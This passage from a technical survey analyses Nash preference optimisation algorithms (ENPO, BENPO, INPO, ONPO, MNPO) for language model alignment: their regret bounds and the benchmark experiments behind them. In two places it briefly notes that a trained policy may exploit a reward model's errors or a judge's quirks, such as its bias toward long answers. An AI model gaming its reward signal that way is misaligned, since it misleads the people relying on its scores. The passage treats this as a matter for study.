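An opponent who always answers A beats π0 with probability 1 − ε and incurs a penalty of β log(1/ε), which equals 1/4 for every β. Staying at π0 therefore leaves a shortfall of at least 1/4 − ε, which is at least 3/16. Nan and colleagues use a narrower measure that allows only opponents from the candidate class. In their proof, the gap is at least 2β KL(π0‖π*), which stays the same from round to round but shrinks as β does.

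The candidate class contains π0, the equilibrium and a long sequence of exact mirror steps from π0 towards the equilibrium. The class therefore includes every policy INPO needs, and INPO lacks only the data to choose between them. As before, the result requires identical samples, which a language model rarely produces.

### ENPO

Exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), by Nan and colleagues, adds deliberate exploration to mirror descent. Its main guarantee rests on three assumptions:

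- The policy class is finite and contains π0 and the equilibrium.
- For every policy in the class that is not already close to the equilibrium, the class also contains the exact mirror step from that policy. This is mirror-descent realizability.
- The log-ratio between any two policies in the class is at most V/β in size, for some constant V ≥ 1.

Mirror-descent realizability is much stronger than the usual assumption that the class contains the target. For example, policies of the form π0(a) exp(θᵀφ(a)) satisfy it if every win rate P(a≻π) is linear in the features φ(a), because the class is then closed under mirror steps. Nobody knows how closely a neural network satisfies the condition.

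In round t, ENPO proceeds as follows:

1. Draw t pairs, with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer chosen in the previous round, and add them to the stored pairs. The explorer plays the part of the enhancer.
2. Draw t opponents from the current policy πt−1 for every stored response, and ask the judge to compare each response with its opponents. The results give estimated win rates P̂(a≻πt−1).
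3. Draw t further responses from πt−1, which need no labels.
4. Choose the new policy πt by fitting the mirror step to the estimated win rates on the stored pairs. The loss also contains a term that rewards a high likelihood for the responses from step 3.
5. Choose the next explorer. Search over alternatives π and sampling policies ν for the combination in which log [ πt/π ] differs most between the responses of πt−1 and those of ν, relative to how much it differs within the stored pairs.

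The fifth step applies the enhancer's uncertainty ratio to policies instead of preference functions. It searches for a response distribution on which some alternative policy would differ greatly from πt, even though the stored pairs give little reason to prefer either policy.

ENPO has to estimate win rates, so it loses INPO's main convenience, which is learning from single labels. Single labels produce the correct update only when both responses come from the current policy, and the explorer's responses don't. Because the opponent changes every round, ENPO also has to re-estimate win rates for the whole stored dataset each time.

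With η = 2β/(1 + 4β²), the regret is at most

[ (1 + 2 exp(η(2V + 1))) / η ] × ( V/β + 20 √(SλT) ), with λ = 16 ( 1 + (V² + 1)/β² ) L²,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here L collects logarithms of T, 1/δ and the number of policies. S is at least 1 and measures how often new policies can disagree on pairs that the earlier data don't cover. It is at most of order C log T, where C is the smallest factor by which a single distribution over pairs can cover every pair of policies. In the three-response example, C is at most 9.

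For small β, the bound grows like √T/β², without the exponential factor. The constants are still large. At β = 0.1, with V = 5/4 as in the example and S = 1, the coefficient of √T is above 30,000, excluding logarithmic factors. If the class lacks the exact mirror step only in a small enough region near the equilibrium, a similar bound holds for the best policy found.

Here T is the number of rounds. Round t requires t²(t + 1) labels, so 100 rounds take about 26 million. Reaching an average gap of ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so the total number of labels grows like 1/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε² for the algorithm of Ye and colleagues. Nan and colleagues aimed to remove the exponential dependence on 1/β, not to minimise the number of labels. ENPO's advantage is that it never fits a preference model or solves for an equilibrium. It still searches all pairs of policies in the class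 for an explorer, a step that DENPO, the version for language models, approximates.

### Why the likelihood term changes sign

Like ENPO, XPO (the exploratory version of DPO) adds a likelihood term to its loss. XPO's term lowers the probability of responses drawn from π0, while ENPO's raises the probability of responses drawn from the current policy.

XPO's added term works as an exploration bonus because it favours policies whose implied reward makes the best achievable score higher. In a game with general preferences, there may be no reward function, and the best achievable score depends on the opponent, so this argument for optimism fails.

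ENPO uses its likelihood term for stability. The average of −log π over responses from πt−1 equals KL(πt−1‖π) plus a constant, so the term keeps the new policy near the current one. With the pairwise loss alone, as with DPO's, probability can move to responses outside the stored pairs without affecting the loss. The likelihood term also fixes this. In the proof, the error of each update has two parts. The likelihood term limits the probability that the new policy wrongly takes away from the current policy's responses, and the explorer limits the error in extrapolating to an opponent's responses.

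The three-response game illustrates the different roles of the main policy and the explorer. After a first round in which every response is B, all candidates have the same pairwise loss. The likelihood term then favours π0 because it gives B the highest probability, so the main policy stays at π0. But the stored pairs contain no information about A or C, to which the equilibrium and π0 assign very different probabilities. The search in step 5 therefore selects an explorer that often produces these rare responses, and they soon appear in the data.

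### BENPO

Nan and colleagues also analyse a variant with stronger tools, called Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO). Like the algorithm of Ye and colleagues, it uses the equilibrium π̂ of a fitted preference function P̂ as its main policy. In each round it draws one response y from π̂, searches all possible responses for the one whose comparison with y is most uncertain, and asks the judge for a single label. The sum of the duality gaps over T rounds is at most a constant times

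d log(TN/δ) / β,

where d is an eluder coefficient and N is the number of candidate preference functions. The bound has no factor exponential in 1/β. It also needs neither mirror-descent realizability nor bounded log-ratios, only a class of preference functions that contains the true one.

The logarithm comes from the same quadratic effect of the KL penalty as in greedy sampling:

gap(π̂) ≤ (4/β) E[ max ( P*(y≻y′) − P̂(y≻y′) )² ],

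where y comes from π̂ and the maximum runs over responses y′. BENPO's search targets exactly this maximum. The enhancer of Ye and colleagues maximises uncertainty over whole policies instead, and a policy's average can hide a large error on a single response. The optimistic method of Wang and colleagues chooses its second response in the same way as BENPO and has a regret bound of the same order.

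BENPO uses one label per round, so reaching an average gap of ε takes a number of labels proportional to d/(βε), up to logarithmic factors. That is far fewer than ENPO needs, but each round requires computing an exact equilibrium and searching through every possible response. Nan and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without solving for an equilibrium in each round.

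## Experiments on language models

Experiments on language models can test three claims from the theory: that fresh comparisons work better than a fixed dataset, that deliberate exploration works better than sampling from the current policy, and that dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption gives better policies. To isolate one of these claims, an experiment must compare methods that differ only in the relevant factor, but most published comparisons change several factors at once.

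In these experiments, researchers train an open model with 3 to 9 billion parameters for a few rounds, use another model instead of people to label the pairs of answers, and report scores on public benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and the usual judge, a GPT-4 model, compares the trained model's answers with its own. Most papers report the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions and compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and the judge scores the answers out of 10.

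### Fresh comparisons against a fixed dataset

Xiong and colleagues tested the claim about online training on Open-LLaMA-3B, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human judge. They compared offline, hybrid and online training at a fixed budget of labels, so that no method could win just by using more labels. Their methods, which include iterative DPO, outperformed ordinary DPO and another offline method called rejection sampling optimisation. They also trained Zephyr-SFT-7B, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting policy won 34.79% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

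Ye and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used 60,000 training prompts, with a preference model based on LLaMA3-8B as the judge. Their online method ran for three rounds. In each round it refitted a preference model to all the data collected so far and trained a new policy from π0 with self-play IPO. It used a best-of-4 tournament in place of the enhancer.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate against offline IPO, by the training judge |
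|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.63% | 12% |
| Offline DPO | 9.33% | 41% |
| Offline IPO | 9.36% | 50% |
| Online self-play IPO | 17.67% | 78% |

The online method nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, but the experiment had no iterative DPO baseline, so the gain could have come from the online data, the general preference model or the extra judging in the tournaments. GPT-4 scored offline IPO, which doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, almost the same as offline DPO, which does. This is weak evidence that the gain came from the online data. Xiong and colleagues reached 34.79% from the same starting model with methods built on Bradley-Terry, which also suggests that the online data mattered more. However, the two projects used different training judges, so comparing their scores can't show which method is better.

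More rounds do not always help. Nan and colleagues extended one INPO run from three rounds to six, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.0 at an earlier checkpoint to 45.6 at the end. A reward model provided the training labels, but a GPT model provided the scores, so one plausible explanation is that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Preference models against reward models

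People who argue for dropping Bradley-Terry often cite accuracy first. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same base model on the same comparisons. They fine-tuned the preference model to output the letter of the better answer, A or B, and used its probability of A as the estimate of P*. They shuffled the order of the answers during training to reduce position bias. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer.

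| Category | Gemma-2B, reward | Gemma-2B, preference | LLaMA3-8B, reward | LLaMA3-8B, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Hard chat | 40.8 | 40.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 81.2 | 82.8 | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| Reasoning | 74.2 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 94.8 |

The preference models were clearly better than the reward models at reasoning and about equal at chat. If anything, the comparison favoured the reward models, because Ye and colleagues had used more than 2,000 GPU-hours to tune the data mixture and settings for them, then kept most of those choices for the preference models.

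The preference model's advantage on reasoning pairs is good evidence for using it as the judge, but weak evidence against Bradley-Terry. A reward function that scored every correct solution above every wrong one would get all these pairs right, so the task contains none of the preference cycles that a reward model cannot represent. The advantage more likely comes from processing two solutions together, which makes mistakes easier to detect. Ye and colleagues suggest that the preference model generalises better, since the training data contained little mathematics or code.

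### Iterative DPO against INPO

Zhang and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in their INPO paper. They trained LLaMA-3-8B for three rounds with iterative DPO and, separately, with INPO, running each method once with labels from a reward model and once with labels from a preference model.

| Method | Labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
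| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5 | 30.6 | 8.28 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.5 | 34.0 | 8.37 |
| INPO | preference model | 41.5 | 38.3 | 8.35 |

INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.2 points on AlpacaEval when both used reward-model labels. Because those labels come from a single score for each response, they contain no cycles, so INPO's lead cannot have come from an ability to represent cyclic preferences.

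If INPO benefits from handling preferences that iterative DPO cannot, it should gain more than iterative DPO from the switch to a preference model. INPO does gain more on AlpacaEval (4.0 points against 0.2), but iterative DPO gains more on Arena-Hard (6.4 points against 4.3). Zhang and colleagues take the overall improvement from preference-model labels as support for general preferences, but the preference model's greater accuracy explains it equally well.

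INPO's lead may be partly due to the shape of its loss. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses, and the judge's best and worst formed the training pair. With reward-model labels, the response with the higher score is always marked as preferred, and on such a pair INPO's loss has a finite target but DPO's does not. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and a version of DPO with a bounded loss would be a useful control.

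Zhang and colleagues also removed INPO's penalty for moving away from π0. With preference-model labels, the AlpacaEval score fell from 41.5 to 37.5 and the Arena-Hard score from 38.3 to 37.3. With reward-model labels, the AlpacaEval score fell by 3.2 points and the Arena-Hard score barely changed.

### Optimistic and multiplayer methods

In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ONPO, which uses the previous round's win rates to anticipate the next opponent. They used two starting models and labels from a preference model.

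| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

All three self-play methods beat iterative DPO here, but the size of the advantage varies widely. INPO led iterative DPO on AlpacaEval by 15.9 points with Llama but by only 3.3 with Mistral. INPO scored 2.7 points higher on AlpacaEval than in the 2024 paper, with the same Llama starting model and preference model, which is a rough indication of how much scores can vary between projects. On Arena-Hard, sampling error alone is about two points with 500 questions, so the 0.6-point difference between INPO and ONPO means little.

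ONPO's larger leads fit the theory that optimism speeds up planning, but the method also trains twice on each batch, once for the auxiliary policy and once for the policy that generates the next responses. A fair test of optimism would give INPO the same amount of training.

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game to several opponents. Their main method, MNPO, resembles INPO, but each update compares the new policy with a weighted mixture of earlier policies. They trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds with labels from a reward model, and GPT-5-mini judged the results. MNPO scored 57.3 on AlpacaEval and 52.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 56.1 and 48.0 for INPO and 56.0 and 43.9 for SPPO. The DPO baseline scored 54.4 and 45.6, but the paper classes it as an offline method, so the useful comparisons are with INPO and SPPO.

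MNPO's AlpacaEval score rose from 53.3 with one player to 54.3 with two, 57.3 with three and 57.4 with four. However, by the paper's count, INPO is also a three-player method, with the current policy and π0 as opponents. Wu and colleagues tried six values for each of MNPO's mixture weights and five step sizes, but ran INPO with the settings from its original paper. That search could explain MNPO's lead of about one point over INPO on AlpacaEval. MNPO was the only method in the main comparison to score above zero on a set of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but its 3.33% corresponds to one problem out of 30.

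Wu and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with three judges and averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Starting model | DPO | INPO | MNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 47.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 |

The methods rank in the same order under every judge, but the margins vary widely. MNPO leads INPO by 4.8 points under the oldest judge and by 1.0 under the newest.

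### A test of exploration

Nan and colleagues compared three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: XPO, which has an exploration bonus; INPO, which has none; and DENPO, the practical version of ENPO. Each ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

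| Method | Step size η | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 34.8 | 36.4 |
| XPO | | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 45.3 ± 2.6 |
| INPO | 133 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 50.8 ± 1.9 |
| INPO | 1,067 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 17.7 ± 5.4 |
| DENPO | 133 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

DENPO did no better than INPO at INPO's best step size. It did better at larger steps, where INPO fell below the starting model. DENPO adds both an explorer and a term that keeps the new policy near the current one. The term alone could explain this pattern, because it is meant to make large steps safe. Separating the two effects would require runs with only one of the additions. With each method at its best setting, XPO came last, even though it explores and assumes a Bradley-Terry model, which suits labels from a reward model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the best DENPO setting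 led the best INPO setting by 2.1 points instead of 4.6.

DENPO's lead over INPO doesn't seem to come from using more compute or pairwise judgements. DENPO used 15.9 GPU-hours per round and INPO used 7.2, so Nan and colleagues gave INPO three more rounds in one run to match the total. INPO's best checkpoint still scored 54.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.9 for DENPO in the matching run. DENPO also needed fewer pairwise judgements over three rounds, 480,000 compared with 600,000 for INPO.

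It is less clear that DENPO explores in the sense of the theory. ENPO's explorer searches for responses on which candidate policies disagree most. DENPO replaces this search with a DPO-style fit to the latest change in the policy. If the fit were exact, the explorer would be

π̃(a) ∝ πt−1(a) × [ πt(a)/πt−1(a) ]^(1/b),

where b is the explorer's own KL weight. For b below 1, this policy exaggerates the latest update. In the three-response game where INPO learns nothing, there is no update to exaggerate, since the main policy stays at π0. The explorer then stays at π0 too, so ENPO's guarantee does not carry over to DENPO.

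The runs also show how far real training can be from the worst case. Under the lower bound, INPO with its default β = 0.0025 could learn nothing from more than 10⁴⁰ pairs, yet it gained 19 points on AlpacaEval from 60,000 prompts. This is probably because Llama-3-8B-Instruct already writes good answers fairly often, so training doesn't have to discover an extremely rare response. The earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues isolates one design choice more cleanly, since only the source of the second response differed, and it found a gap of 1.8 points. Neither experiment tests prompts that the starting model almost never answers well, where the theory predicts that exploration matters most.

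### Judges and answer length

Ye and colleagues measured the 78% win rate with the same preference model that labelled the training data. This is the correct measure for the theorem, because that model serves as P*. But a policy can raise its win rate by exploiting the model's quirks. AlpacaEval tests whether the gain holds under a different judge, GPT-4. The two judges can disagree. Offline IPO beat offline DPO by 59 to 41 under the preference model, whereas GPT-4 scored them equally.

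Answer length is another problem, because language-model judges tend to rate long answers higher. In the INPO experiments, policies trained on preference-model labels wrote answers that were 12% longer on AlpacaEval and 22% longer on Arena-Hard than policies trained on reward-model labels. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score adjusts for this, but the Arena-Hard scores are plain win rates, so length may explain part of the 4.3-point gain there. Answers were about 3% shorter when the penalty for moving away from π0 was kept.

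A high AlpacaEval score is also weak evidence of general ability. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with ONPO scored 48.6, well above the 34.4 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but the larger model scored higher on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. On six academic benchmarks, iterative DPO and INPO averaged 58.7 and 59.1, a much smaller difference than on AlpacaEval. The policies trained in these comparisons had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether the differences persist in larger models, which may already write good answers to most of the prompts.

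### How far the experiments are from the theorems

The KL weights in the DENPO experiments make most of the bounds too loose to be informative. At β = 0.0025, the factor exp(1/β) in the guarantees for greedy sampling is about 10¹⁷⁴. ENPO's bound has no exponential factor, but at β = 0.000625, the value in the best DENPO setting, its constants alone would require more than 10¹⁷ rounds before the bound on the average gap fell below 1, and the experiments ran for three rounds. The online theorem of Ye and colleagues does not contain β, but it requires an exact enhancer, which best-of-4 sampling does not provide.

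Such weak penalties also change the target, which is the regularised equilibrium. If one response wins one percentage point more often than another, the ratio of their probabilities in the equilibrium is exp(0.01/β) times the ratio under π0. This factor is 55 at β = 0.0025 and about 9 million at β = 0.000625.

The step sizes are just as far from the theory. ONPO's theorem requires η to be at most 1/2, but the experiments used values from 67 to 200. For INPO at β = 0.0025, the convergence result with a constant step allows steps of up to 0.01, but the default was 133. In the best DENPO setting, ηβ is 2/3, so the update gives π0 twice as much weight as the current policy. This update is close to repeated best response, which under a weak penalty spirals away from the equilibrium of the 0.8 cycle. Such instability may never appear in the experiments, because they run only three rounds and use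 a judge whose preferences contain no cycles.

Several implementations also differ from the analysed algorithms. Ye and colleagues found that IPO did not normally converge with the log-probability of the whole response, so they divided it by the response's length. INPO's proof that single labels give the correct update requires two independent responses from the current policy, but its experiments used the best and worst of eight responses. ONPO's guarantee covers the average policy, whereas its experiments used the last one for evaluation.

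Benchmark scores also leave out the KL penalty. When Ye and colleagues tried three KL weights for offline IPO, the policy with β = 0.1 beat the β = 0.5 policy in 67% of comparisons and the β = 1.0 policy in 77%. These win rates do not show which policy is closest to its own regularised equilibrium. None of the benchmark scores measures a duality gap, which would require training an opponent to beat the finished policy.

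### Judges with cyclic preferences

The strongest argument for general preference models is that they can represent cyclic preferences, but these experiments hardly test it. The MNPO and DENPO comparisons used labels from reward models, which rank all the responses to a prompt and so cannot have cyclic preferences. The preference model used for the INPO and ONPO results could have had them, but the benchmark scores don't show whether it did, or whether the policies handled any cycles well.

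Wu and colleagues tested a variant of MNPO with three reward models that represented different preferences. They trained one policy on each reward model, with the other two policies as its opponents. The three policies scored between 56.0 and 59.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with averages of 54.3 to 55.7 when only two policies were used. This variant has no convergence guarantee, because the policies do not share one preference function. It also leaves out the difficult case, in which a policy has to learn from the pooled votes.

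A sharper test would pool the votes of three reward models, since a majority of them can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the example with three groups of labellers. Researchers could select prompts that produce such cycles, train iterative DPO and INPO on the same majority labels, and then train an opponent against each finished policy. If cycles limit Bradley-Terry methods, INPO's advantage should be larger on those prompts than on prompts where the three models agree.
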